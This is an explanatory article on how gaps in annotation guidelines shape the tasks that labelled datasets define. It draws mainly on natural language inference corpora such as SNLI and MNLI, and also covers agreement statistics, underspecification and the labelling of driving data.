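# Underspecified annotation guidelines and the tasks that labelled datasets define

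## How labelled examples specify a task

Most machine-learning classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. A company might want software to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It pays people, called annotators, to sort several thousand by hand, and a training program then adjusts the classifier until its answers match theirs. The annotators follow annotation guidelines, which are written definitions of the labels and instructions for assigning them. Guidelines never cover every case. If they do not mention mixed reviews, for example, two annotators can follow them exactly and still give different labels to a review that praises the food but criticises the service. A kind of case that the guidelines leave undecided is called a gap.

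When the guidelines don't settle a case, annotators still have to enter a label. They fall back on habit, guess, or imitate examples they have seen, and the dataset doesn't distinguish these labels from the ones that the guidelines did settle. A classifier learns from the labels, not the guidelines, so the task that a finished dataset defines may differ from the task its makers described. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in natural language inference, where both the instructions and the labels are open to inspection.

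### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a program reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual three answers: entailment if one can infer the hypothesis from the premise, contradiction if one can infer its negation, and neutral for "all the other cases". For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" contradicts "The man is sleeping". "An older and younger man smiling" is neutral towards "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor", because the premise could be true with or without the cats.

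The sentence pairs just quoted come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it from photo captions and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). A second large dataset, MNLI, followed in 2018 with similar instructions but other kinds of text, including letters, fiction and telephone conversations.

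Since neutral takes whatever is left over, the three labels cover every possible pair, but only once someone has decided what it means to "infer" one sentence from another. In formal semantics, the strict definition is that a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the text is true. In 2005 a European research network called PASCAL ran the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, a competition that used only two labels, True and False. The three-way version arrived with the fourth challenge in 2008, according to the history in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026). *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) gives a looser definition, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically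 infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", given ordinary background knowledge.

The two definitions give different labels to real pairs. One text in the challenge mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, he could have been wounded that May and died in 1994. The organisers labelled the pair True anyway, because no ordinary reader would interpret the text that way. They also labelled True a pair that infers from Yemen being an Arab state that its national language is Arabic. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used this looser standard in 2011. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) remark in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that language-technology researchers have rarely if ever evaluated systems against the possible-worlds definition.

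Two kinds of inference cause particular trouble here. One is presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted, such as Jo having a cat in "Jo's cat yawned". The usual test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see which inferences still hold. Neither "Jo's cat didn't yawn" nor "Did Jo's cat yawn?" implies that a cat yawned, but both still suggest that Jo has one.

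An implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying it. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do. According to a second entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker can take this back without contradiction by adding "Indeed, all do". "Some athletes smoke" therefore does not entail "Not all athletes smoke" on the possible-worlds definition, but it may well do so on Dagan and colleagues' definition, since many readers of the first sentence would think the second most likely true.

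Presuppositions can lead to different labels for the same premise and hypothesis. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) gives the premise "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" and the hypothesis "John has a wetsuit". People judge this pair to be entailment. The formal theories that the paper tests predict neutral, because they treat the premise as presupposing only that John has a wetsuit if he dives. An annotator who can define all three labels therefore still does not know which one to enter.

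### From the instruction to the trained model

One SNLI pair shows how a dataset reduces such judgements to one label for a model to learn. Bowman and colleagues showed a crowd worker the caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", without the photo, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the one that might be true, the worker wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", which gave the pair the label neutral. Four other workers then read both sentences and each chose a label. Two chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. With the first worker's label, neutral had three of the five votes, enough to become the gold label, the single answer that the dataset records as correct.

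When no label reached three votes, which happened in about 2% of the pairs checked, Bowman and colleagues entered a dash instead of a label and left the pair out of training and evaluation. They had only about a tenth of the corpus checked, including all 20,000 pairs reserved for developing and testing models. More than nine in ten of the training pairs therefore carry the label of one person, the worker who wrote the hypothesis.

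Training discards more of the record. An ordinary classifier takes the premise and hypothesis as one string of text and outputs three probabilities that add up to one. The training program looks up which position holds the gold label, computes a penalty that grows as the probability at that position falls, and adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over the whole dataset, usually several times. The procedure doesn't use the worker's instructions or the dissenting votes on the umbrella. The names of the labels don't affect what the classifier learns either, since swapping "entailment" and "neutral" throughout the files produces the same classifier with two of its outputs renamed. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, describe this set-up as assigning "a label without inherent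 meaning".

Their example uses three restaurant comments. The first two, "This was the best pizza I've ever had" and "You can get better sushi for half the price", have different labels. The label for the third, "Pizza was average. Not worth the price", depends on the task. It matches the first comment's label if the task is to spot comments about pizza, and the second's if the task is to spot comments about prices. The two labelled comments fit either task, so an annotator needs the task description to label the third.

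### Measuring agreement

Dataset makers usually check their labels by having several people label the same items and counting how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. The standard correction is a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first entailment challenge, two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. Half the pairs were True and half False, so two judges guessing in those proportions would both say True a quarter of the time and both say False another quarter, which puts chance agreement at 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, the figure Dagan and colleagues report and call moderate. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would fall to one third, and the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.7. SNLI's overall kappa, calculated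 with a version of the formula for more than two annotators, also happens to be 0.70. By label, it ranges from 0.60 for neutral to 0.77 for contradiction.

Kappa measures how much annotators agree but not why. Annotators who share an unwritten habit will agree as well as those who apply a clear rule, so a high kappa does not prove that the guidelines produced the agreement.

Low agreement between annotators can tempt dataset makers to remove the disputed examples. Dagan and colleagues discarded the 20% of pairs on which their judges disagreed, and one of the organisers then removed a further 13% that might have seemed controversial, so about a third of the original pairs were lost. When outside teams later relabelled all or part of the remaining set, they matched the gold labels 91% to 96% of the time, which is about what one would expect after this filtering. The organisers wanted a test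 that different groups could accept, and the filter was reasonable for that purpose. But disagreement is also the most visible sign of a gap in the guidelines. Discarding the disputed pairs doesn't fill the gap, and it removes most of the examples from which people or models could have learned how annotators handle it.

### The stated task and the implied task

Philosophers distinguish the intension of an expression, roughly its definition, from its extension, the set of things it picks out. "The capital of France" and "the largest city in France" have different intensions but pick out the same city. Someone given only the examples France–Paris, Japan–Tokyo and Egypt–Cairo could not tell whether the task is to name a country's capital or its largest city. More examples where the two are the same would not help, but Australia would, because its capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney.

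Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, applies the distinction to language tasks. Researchers specify a task intensionally, by a description such as "classification of entailment relations between sentence pairs", and extensionally, by a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs. To produce the dataset, annotators follow instructions that turn the description into something they can act on. A longer treatment, *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), writes the dataset as a set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) and states the assumption that every y is the output the task assigns to its x. This assumption fails in a gap, where the description assigns no output but the dataset contains one.

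A dataset's stated task can differ from its implied task. The stated task is the written definition in the guidelines or in the paper that introduces the dataset. The implied task is the labelling rule that the dataset's examples support.

A task's written definition and its labelled examples can change independently. The organisers of the first entailment challenge published their definition twice. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if one can infer the hypothesis's meaning from the text's, "as would typically be interpreted by people". The 2006 version added the phrase "most likely true". Both versions say their definition matches the criteria given to the annotators, and both report 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs, so the labelled data seem to have stayed the same while the stated task changed.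 Annotators can also label a kind of case consistently when no instruction covers it. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) says that one labelling convention of SNLI and MNLI grew out of the way workers wrote SNLI's sentences from photo captions "rather than from any written rule". A model trained on those labels can learn the convention even though the instructions don't state it.

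Schlangen recommends verifying a dataset by checking that each output is correct under the task description, and also arguing that the examples represent the task well. Accurately captioned pictures of giraffes, for example, make a poor dataset for image description in general. Verification works only to the extent that the description determines which outputs are correct. A checker given only the word "entailment" has to decide how it applies to "John has a wetsuit", just as the annotator did.

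### Many rules fit the same labels

So far the implied task has sounded like a single rule waiting in the data. Usually the data fit a great many. Take two rules for NLI:

- Rule A: count whatever the premise asserts and whatever it takes for granted, in any type of sentence.
- Rule B: do the same if the premise is an assertion. If it is a question, label the pair neutral, because a question makes no claim from which anything could follow.

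| Premise | Hypothesis | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo's cat yawned. | A cat yawned. | entailment | entailment |
| Jo's cat yawned. | Jo has a cat. | entailment | entailment |
| Jo's cat yawned. | Jo has never had a pet. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Jo's cat didn't yawn. | Jo has a cat. | entailment | entailment |
| Jo's cat yawned. | Jo's cat is old. | neutral | neutral |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | Jo has a cat. | entailment | neutral |

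Both rules are reasonable. Rule A is close to Dagan and colleagues' definition, since a person who reads the question would typically infer that Jo has a cat. Rule B suits someone who thinks of entailment as a relation between sentences that are true or false, since a question is neither. If every premise in the training data is an assertion, the two rules match the labels equally well, and adding more data of that kind would not change this. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source does not distinguish the rules either if those pairs contain no questions.

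The way examples are collected can also unintentionally leave a dataset consistent with more than one definition of its task. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, observe that an SNLI premise is always possible, because an accurate caption of a photograph describes something that happened. On the possible-worlds definition, an impossible premise entails every hypothesis, because there is no world in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. If the definition also requires the premise to be possible, an impossible premise entails nothing. The two definitions differ only on impossible premises, so pairs written from captions according to the instructions can't show which one is meant.

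Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the rules consistent with a given set of labels in a finite task. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k labels, and the labels of m inputs are known. Each of the remaining n − m inputs can take any of the k labels independently of the others, so exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ complete labellings agree with the known labels. With ten unlabelled sentence pairs and three possible labels, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such labellings. For any one of the ten pairs, 3⁹ = 19,683 of them assign entailment, 19,683 assign neutral and 19,683 assign contradiction, so the known labels alone do not favour any of the three.

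The count of 59,049 shows that something other than the labels must determine which labelling a learner arrives at. It doesn't measure how uncertain a real model's answers are, because most of those labellings treat near-identical questions differently, and no practical learner would arrive at them. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts Tom Mitchell's 1980 version of this argument, in which a learner that only stores its examples can predict nothing beyond them, so it needs some way to choose among the generalisations that fit. A learner's built-in preferences are usually called its inductive bias, a term that doesn't imply prejudice. Mitchell's examples include knowledge of the subject, the intended use of the result, and a preference for simple and general rules.

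Choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples settles less than one would hope, because what counts as simple depends on the language in which the rules are written. Ebtekar and colleagues work with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round at 19, and three known values: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits. So does g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), because the added product is zero at all three points. At 0, f gives 0 and g gives 9. Almost everyone prefers f, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that nothing in the data favours it, and that a preference for low-degree polynomials would do badly on other functions that people also find simple, such as rounding down to a multiple of ten. In the example of Jo's cat, even intuition doesn't clearly favour one rule. Rule A is shorter to state, but "a question makes no claim" is a familiar idea, and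 a learner that already treats question marks as a strong signal might find Rule B easier.

In a modern classifier, the preferences depend on many choices that nobody made with presuppositions in mind. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, summarises the idea that D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification in 2020. A training pipeline, from the data and their preparation to the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, is underspecified when it can produce many predictors that perform alike in validation but behave differently in use. Two teams could train on identical NLI labels, report the same test accuracy and ship models that disagree about every question in a customer's files. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual models do this, because the counting argument cannot predict how any of them will treat those questions.

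Every model has to generalize beyond its examples, and many do it well. When the guidelines determine the right label for a case, someone can check the model's guess by labelling a few new examples according to them. This check isn't possible for cases the guidelines don't cover. If they don't cover questions, for example, there is no correct label for "Did Jo's cat yawn?" to compare with the model's output, and nobody could show from the guidelines that a model that answers neutral has made a mistake.

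## Checking an instruction for cases it does not decide

Anyone can look for gaps in guidelines before labelling starts. One method is to go through the instruction clause by clause and try to construct an item that two annotators could label differently. If the wording supports both labels, the clause has a gap. The SNLI and MNLI instructions are good for practice because they are short and the finished datasets show how workers interpreted them.

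### The SNLI instructions

Bowman and colleagues told workers to write three captions for a photo they could not see, "using only the caption and what you know about the world". One had to be "definitely a true description of the photo", one "might be" true, and one had to be definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

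The opening clause lets workers use their knowledge of the world but sets no limit on it. To accept "There are animals outdoors", a worker has to know that dogs are animals and also assume that the field is outdoors, though some sports fields are indoors. So "definitely" can't mean true in every conceivable case, but the sample doesn't show how unlikely an exception has to be before a worker may ignore it.

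The words "description of the photo" establish that the new sentence has to be true of the photo, so a worker who reads about a dog lying in the grass doesn't need to consider other dogs in other places. But the phrase doesn't settle whether the caption covers everything in the photo, or how to treat things that the caption suggests without stating. Suppose the caption is "Some of the children are on the swings" and the new sentence is "Not all of the children are on the swings". If somebody looking at the photo wrote "some", that is good evidence that at least one child was elsewhere. But the word "definitely" in the instruction is a reason to reject the new sentence, since the caption would still be accurate if every child were on a swing.

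"Might be" covers everything from nearly certain to barely possible. A caption about puppies chasing a stick describes a common sight, but a caption saying the dogs are fleeing a bear would also be neutral.

Bowman and colleagues explained the false caption by saying that it is "impossible for the dogs to be both running and sitting". This is true only if the pets on the couch are the dogs in the field and both captions describe the same moment. Workers had to infer both assumptions from the example.

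Workers who write sentences can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing clear cases. The gaps mattered more to the workers who later checked the pairs, because they had similar instructions but had to label whatever somebody else had written. Bowman and colleagues also linked the instructions to a page of frequently asked questions, which grew during data collection, so workers who joined late had slightly different guidance from those who joined early.

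### One event or two

Bowman and colleagues had thought hard about whether two sentences describe the same thing. The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if both report the same sinking, because one boat can't sink in two oceans. If they may report different sinkings, the pair is neutral. Entailment depends on the same decision. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if the city is New York, and otherwise the pair is neutral.

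They wanted a single correct label for every pair, so they needed one policy for the whole dataset, but both available policies gave bad results. If annotators never assume that both sentences describe the same event, they will find few contradictions, and only where a sentence makes a sweeping claim, such as "No boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic". If annotators always assume it, unrelated sentences contradict each other. "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both an appointment to a court and a lunch.

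SICK, a 2014 dataset of almost 10,000 sentence pairs, shows what can happen when nobody chooses a policy. *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) reports that the sentences came from picture captions, but the annotators didn't know this and had one example of each label instead of strict definitions. They labelled "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag" as neutral. Yet *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) reports that many of SICK's contradictions hold only if both sentences are about the same thing, such as "An ogre does not snore" and "An ogre snores". A model can therefore be trained on the same kind of negation with two different labels.

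In SNLI, workers had reason to assume that both sentences were about one event, because both had to describe the same scene in a photo from the same perspective. A worker who read "A dog is lying in the grass" could assume that this dog was the most prominent thing in the photo, and very likely the only dog, and could write a false caption about it. A photo of a sinking boat normally shows one boat in one ocean, so if the Pacific caption is true, the Atlantic caption is false. Bowman and colleagues thought that this greatly reduced the problem without completely solving it.

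Unrelated sentences can still contradict each other under this policy, but the photo makes this easier to accept. SNLI pairs the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction, which is sensible for two captions of one photo, since a road with a crowd beside it isn't lonely. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that without the shared scene the two events are probably unrelated and the label would be neutral. Someone who took the two sentences from different newspapers would be wrong to call them contradictory. A model can't determine from the sentences alone whether they describe the same scene.

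People can also disagree about how much of the scene in the photo a caption covers. SNLI pairs "A young boy in a field of flowers carrying a ball" with "dog in pool" and labels the pair a contradiction. Kalouli and colleagues think the pair should clearly be neutral, because the boy and the dog are different things. One could defend the original label by saying that nobody would caption a photo of a dog in a pool by mentioning only a boy and some flowers.

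An experiment in the same paper suggests that writing the assumption down isn't enough. Kalouli and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to imagine each premise as a picture's caption and to treat it as everything they knew about the world of that picture. If both sentences mentioned a man in red pants, the students were to assume that he was the same man. Even so, the pair "Two sumo ringers are fighting" and "A man is riding a water toy in the water" was labelled a contradiction because the subjects and activities were "completely different". Kalouli and colleagues had intended the label to be neutral. But their guidelines gave an example of when to treat two people as the same person and no example of when not to, and a student who took the premise as a full account of the picture would conclude that it contained no water toy. They recommend stating explicitly that sentences can contradict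 each other only if they refer to the same thing, but annotators would still need to know how to tell whether they do.

### From a photo to "a situation or event"

Some kinds of sentence can't accompany a photo. Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, in *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, ask what image the caption "all men are human" would describe. For MNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of speech and writing, including government reports and travel guides, so they had to reword the instructions, and they wrote five versions for different kinds of text. The non-fiction version tells workers that "The line will describe a situation or event". For each line, workers write one statement about that situation or event that is "definitely correct",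 one that "might be correct" and one that is "definitely incorrect". As in SNLI, they may use what they know about the world.

The new wording still ties the hypothesis to whatever the premise describes, but it gives workers much less guidance on what that is. Unlike a photo, which has edges and shows a single moment, a situation can last for years, and two readers can disagree about what belongs to it.

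One MNLI premise states that certain people can't restrict the timing of a product's release after it is issued. The hypothesis is "They cannot restrict timing of the release of the product". Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, observe that the hypothesis is true for the time after the product is issued but uncertain for the time before, and that the guidelines don't specify which time counts. The gap caused little disagreement on this pair. When the ChaosNLI project collected 100 new labels for each of a set of difficult pairs, 90 of the 100 annotators chose entailment for this one.

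It can also be unclear which event the premise is about. For example, the premise "Unfortunately, the magnet schools began the undoing of desegregation in Charlotte" is paired with the hypothesis "Desegregation was becoming disbanded in Charlotte thanks to the magnet schools". The hypothesis follows if the event is the undoing of desegregation, but "thanks to" contradicts the premise if its point is that the undoing was unfortunate. In ChaosNLI, 81 annotators chose entailment and 13 chose contradiction.

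Williams and colleagues expected trouble with the boat problem because they doubted that anyone could write rules about shared reference that an untrained annotator would easily understand. After some trial and error and discussions with their annotators, they were surprised to find that it was "not a major issue". Individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% in SNLI, and all five annotators agreed on 58.2% of the checked pairs, compared with 58.3% in SNLI. They took this as a sign that the annotators had agreed on a single definition of the task and applied it consistently to every kind of text.

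Like a high kappa, though, those figures show that the annotators shared a practice but not that the instructions produced it. Workers wrote each hypothesis with the premise in front of them, so they had little reason to produce pairs like the judge and the sandwich, where the policy on shared events matters most. Chen and colleagues examined 500 relabelled pairs from each dataset and judged that about 46% of the MNLI pairs and 47% of the SNLI pairs left it unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same things. The MNLI sample came from pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so the share across all of MNLI is probably lower.

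### A checklist of gaps

The doubts about these two sets of instructions fall into five kinds. The table gives a test pair for each kind, with two labels that an annotator could defend.

| What to check | Premise | Hypothesis | Defensible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs for which the relation is undefined | Did Loral harm national security? | National security was not in danger. | contradiction, neutral |
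| Whether both sentences describe the same event or thing | A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean. | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. | contradiction, neutral |
| Presuppositions and implicatures | Smith did not know that ITEL had won the contract. | ITEL won the contract. | entailment, neutral |
| Degree of certainty and use of world knowledge | (Someone has just called something absurd.) Sir James nodded again. | Sir James thinks it's absurd. | entailment, neutral |
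| A leftover class that holds unlike cases | Two dogs are running through a field. | Dogs are mammals. | entailment, neutral |

The Loral question comes from MNLI, which labels the pair a contradiction. In *When Truth Matters*, Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023) argue for a broader version of Rule B from the example of Jo's cat. In their version, only an assertion can entail or contradict anything, and only if it is clear what would make it true. If a listener replied to the Loral question with "So you claim that somebody did harm national security", the right answer would be "I didn't say that!" The same objection applies to commands, wishes and fragments. MNLI labels the wish "Happy Hanukkah, everybody!" as entailing "Everyone, have a happy Hanukkah!", and the fragment "The kids" as contradicting "The adults". Williams and colleagues filtered their source texts very little, and Gubelmann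 and colleagues found that about 15% of the premises in a sample they checked were not assertions.

SNLI's workers could also write fragments, but the photo made some of them easier to read as claims. "Dog in pool" reads naturally as a claim that the photo shows a dog in a pool, while "The kids" is not a claim on its own.

Gubelmann and colleagues conclude that all such pairs should be neutral. This fits the definitions in the MNLI paper, where entailment means that the hypothesis is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true", contradiction means that it is necessarily false or inappropriate, and neutral means that neither condition applies. A question is never true, so neither condition applies and the pair is neutral. But the workers had a different definition, in which a neutral sentence "might be correct about the situation or event in the line". If a line describes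 no situation, none of their three sentences can be correct about it, so under this definition neutral fits the Loral pair no better than contradiction does.

Under a definition from linguistics, one question entails another if every answer to the first also answers the second. Jiang and de Marneffe think that some annotators follow something like it. When a speaker asked "do you have small kids" and the hypothesis was "Do you have any children?", 65 out of 100 annotators chose entailment. Strictly, even this pair does not meet the definition, since someone without small kids may have grown-up ones. The definition also does not distinguish neutral pairs of questions from contradictory ones. For "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 annotators chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction.

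Doubts about whether two sentences describe the same thing aren't limited to events. In another MNLI pair, the premise says that Nur Jahan's father "served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis gives that office to her husband, Jahangir. The sentences contradict each other if there was only one Mughal prime minister, but both men could have held the post at different times. Of the 100 annotators, 24 chose entailment, 45 chose neutral and 31 chose contradiction.

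The ITEL pair is adapted from FraCaS, a collection of 346 inference problems from the 1990s. In the original, Smith knew that ITEL had won, and it follows that ITEL won. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues suggest adding a version in which Smith did not know. This version still presupposes the win, so an annotator who counts presuppositions will choose entailment. Another might choose neutral, reasoning that the premise would also be true if ITEL had lost, because Smith couldn't have known that it won. Jiang and de Marneffe give an example of implicature from MNLI. In the premise, "some of the most authentic" papyrus is on sale at a particular village in Cairo, and in the hypothesis, authentic papyrus is sold nowhere else. The hypothesis is false if "some" suggests "not all", and undecided otherwise. Three of the five annotators chose contradiction and two chose neutral.

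Jiang and de Marneffe classify both presupposition and implicature as uncertainty about what sentences mean, not as faults in the guidelines. This fits the papyrus example, because readers have to work out what the writer meant by "some". It is harder to explain their presupposition example this way, where the premise is "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed". Two people can agree that the question presupposes a change and still not know whether this is enough for the contradiction label. MNLI's annotators favoured contradiction by three votes to two, but 76 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators chose neutral. The guidelines could have specified which label to use in one more sentence.

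Sir James's nod probably means that he agrees, and 63 annotators chose entailment on that basis, while 35 chose neutral. Entailment is the better answer under the "most likely true" standard of Dagan and colleagues, but neutral is better if "definitely" is read literally. Similar doubts arise when annotators use world knowledge to interpret ordinary words. Kalouli and colleagues asked 12 students whether a dog standing "on a hill covered by grass" was standing on the side of a mountain. Three chose entailment, four contradiction and five neutral.

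Guidelines can acknowledge this kind of gap without closing it. The Q&A page *labeling news text*, written for workers on a different sentence-pair task, warns them that the right label depends on "what kinds of background assumptions seem reasonable to you" and tells them to use common sense. Two workers with different assumptions can both follow this advice and still choose different labels.

The mammals pair tests neutral, the leftover class. An annotator could label "Dogs are mammals" entailment, because it is definitely correct given what anyone knows about the world, or neutral, because it has nothing to do with these two dogs or their run. If it is labelled neutral, it gets the same label as "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true, and as cases where nobody can tell what the premise means. One MNLI premise is just the words "profit rather", and 90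 of 100 annotators chose neutral for the hypothesis "Our profit has not been good". A model trained on these labels gets no information about whether an annotator found the hypothesis possible, irrelevant or impossible to judge. Some researchers have proposed splitting the class, and Chen and colleagues used a separate label for unclear reference when they annotated 1,143 pairs for a study of fact-checking.

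In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues report a small experiment comparing SNLI's wording with guidelines that address some of these points. They gave the same 100 pairs to three groups of three students. One group had SNLI's wording, adapted for labelling, another had more detailed guidelines with a rule about shared reference, and the third had only a brief definition of each label. They expected half of the pairs to be controversial, for reasons such as unclear reference and loosely defined words. On that half, the agreement score was 51.9 with SNLI's wording, 52.5 with the detailed guidelines and 38.9 with the brief definitions.

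The researchers concluded that SNLI's wording "leaves much room for interpretation". The difference was larger on the pairs that the students found hardest, where the detailed guidelines scored 35.3 and SNLI's wording scored 20.6. But each group picked its own hard pairs, so these scores aren't directly comparable, and one eccentric annotator in a group of three can change the score considerably. On the controversial pairs shared by all the groups, the extra detail made almost no difference.

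### Guidelines for driving data

Most of the checklist also works for tasks that don't involve sentence pairs. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about the data used to train automated driving systems. To produce this data, annotators draw boxes around objects in recordings from cameras and other sensors, and label each object as a car, a pedestrian and so on.

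One interviewee, a senior university researcher, recalled guidelines that referred to "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word, so annotators interpreted it differently. A man at a bus stop with his back to the road is relevant if the word covers anyone who could step in front of the car, but not if it covers only people who seem about to. As with "definitely", annotators have to set their own threshold. The same researcher mentioned uncertainty about whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. Annotators may also have to decide whether the person and the scooter are one object or two, which is a version of the same-thing question.

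A data scientist described a project where it was unclear at first how to annotate scenes with poor visibility. If a dark shape at the roadside is probably a person, one annotator may mark it and another leave it out. When a parked van hides half of a cyclist, an annotator could draw the box around the visible half or the whole cyclist. Saeeda and colleagues list ambiguous guidelines for partly hidden objects among the causes of inaccurate boxes. Another interviewee had used a list of classes from the United States that had no entry for trams. An annotator using that list has to label a tram as something else or put it in a catch-all class, if there is one.

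The interviews record recollections and don't measure how often annotators disagreed. The "relevant" and scooter examples both came from the same person. These examples show that such gaps occur in work where safety is at stake, but not how common they are.

The interviewees also described obstacles to closing gaps in the instructions. A machine-learning expert had often heard annotators say that they could do better if they knew what the data would be used to train. Knowing the purpose would help them interpret "relevant", since an emergency-braking system needs to recognise people who might step into the road. Longer guidelines can cover more cases, but a perception expert at a data-annotation company objected that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand them. A testing expert said that people cannot write explicit rules for situations they have not foreseen.

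Checking for kinds of gap avoids part of that last difficulty, because someone listing vehicles can decide what annotators should do with an unlisted vehicle without having thought of trams. For other surprises, annotators need a way to report cases that the guidelines don't cover. Workers on SNLI and MNLI had a box below their three sentences for reporting problems, but Saeeda and colleagues found that some driving projects had no way to flag unusual cases.

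## Deciding which cases to settle and which to leave to annotators

Someone who finds a gap in annotation guidelines can write a rule for it or leave annotators to use their own judgement. Researchers on textual inference argued over this choice in 2005 and 2006, soon after the first PASCAL challenge and about ten years before SNLI.

### The exchange of 2005 and 2006

In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) wanted to specify which kinds of inference the task covered. They listed three kinds that linguists can define: entailments (which follow from what the author asserts), presuppositions and implicatures. They also included inferences from common knowledge, such as the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, but found these inferences harder to define.

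They think all of these should count, unless the sentence itself cancels an implicature. This policy would settle two of the doubtful pairs in the checklist of gaps. "Smith did not know that ITEL had won the contract" would entail that ITEL won. The premise that some of the most authentic papyrus is on sale in a Cairo village would contradict the claim that nowhere else sells it.

Their best evidence came from the challenge's own labels. One text mentions cows with BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease", and the hypothesis is that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for the disease. The organisers labelled the pair True, although a reader has to know what BSE stands for. Another text quotes Kurt Cobain of Nirvana and mentions his "Teen Spirit", and the hypothesis is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. They labelled this pair False, although anyone who knows the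 song would accept the hypothesis. A system trained on both pairs can't learn a consistent policy on common knowledge from them.

Zaenen and colleagues doubted that data alone would sort out these distinctions soon, because they are subtle. For example, "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the writer to Ames's success, but "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not.

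Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that textual inference is hard to define precisely but easy to recognise, and that language technology needs it in its broad form. One of his examples is a customer's message, "My Squeezebox regularly skips during music playback". The company would like its software to conclude that the customer has set up the music player and can hear music through it. The company gains nothing from knowing whether these conclusions come from the meanings of the words or from knowledge of how music players work, and most annotators couldn't say which. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk, describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. According to *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022), he wanted a more "natural" task that untrained people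 could do without guidelines or definitions.

Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied to Manning in *Circumscribing is not excluding* (2006). The distinction in the title matters because Manning's objection is strongest against a task that excludes useful inferences. In their 2005 paper, they had already called it pointless to exclude facts like Baghdad's location, and had asked only for a clearer definition of which facts count. They did want to drop a few pairs, including one that required specialised legal knowledge about sexual discrimination, but their main proposal was to add pairs built around each kind of inference. If a dataset marks each pair with its kind of inference, a company can ignore the marks and train on everything, while a linguist can test presuppositions separately, though someone has to do the extra work of assigning the marks.

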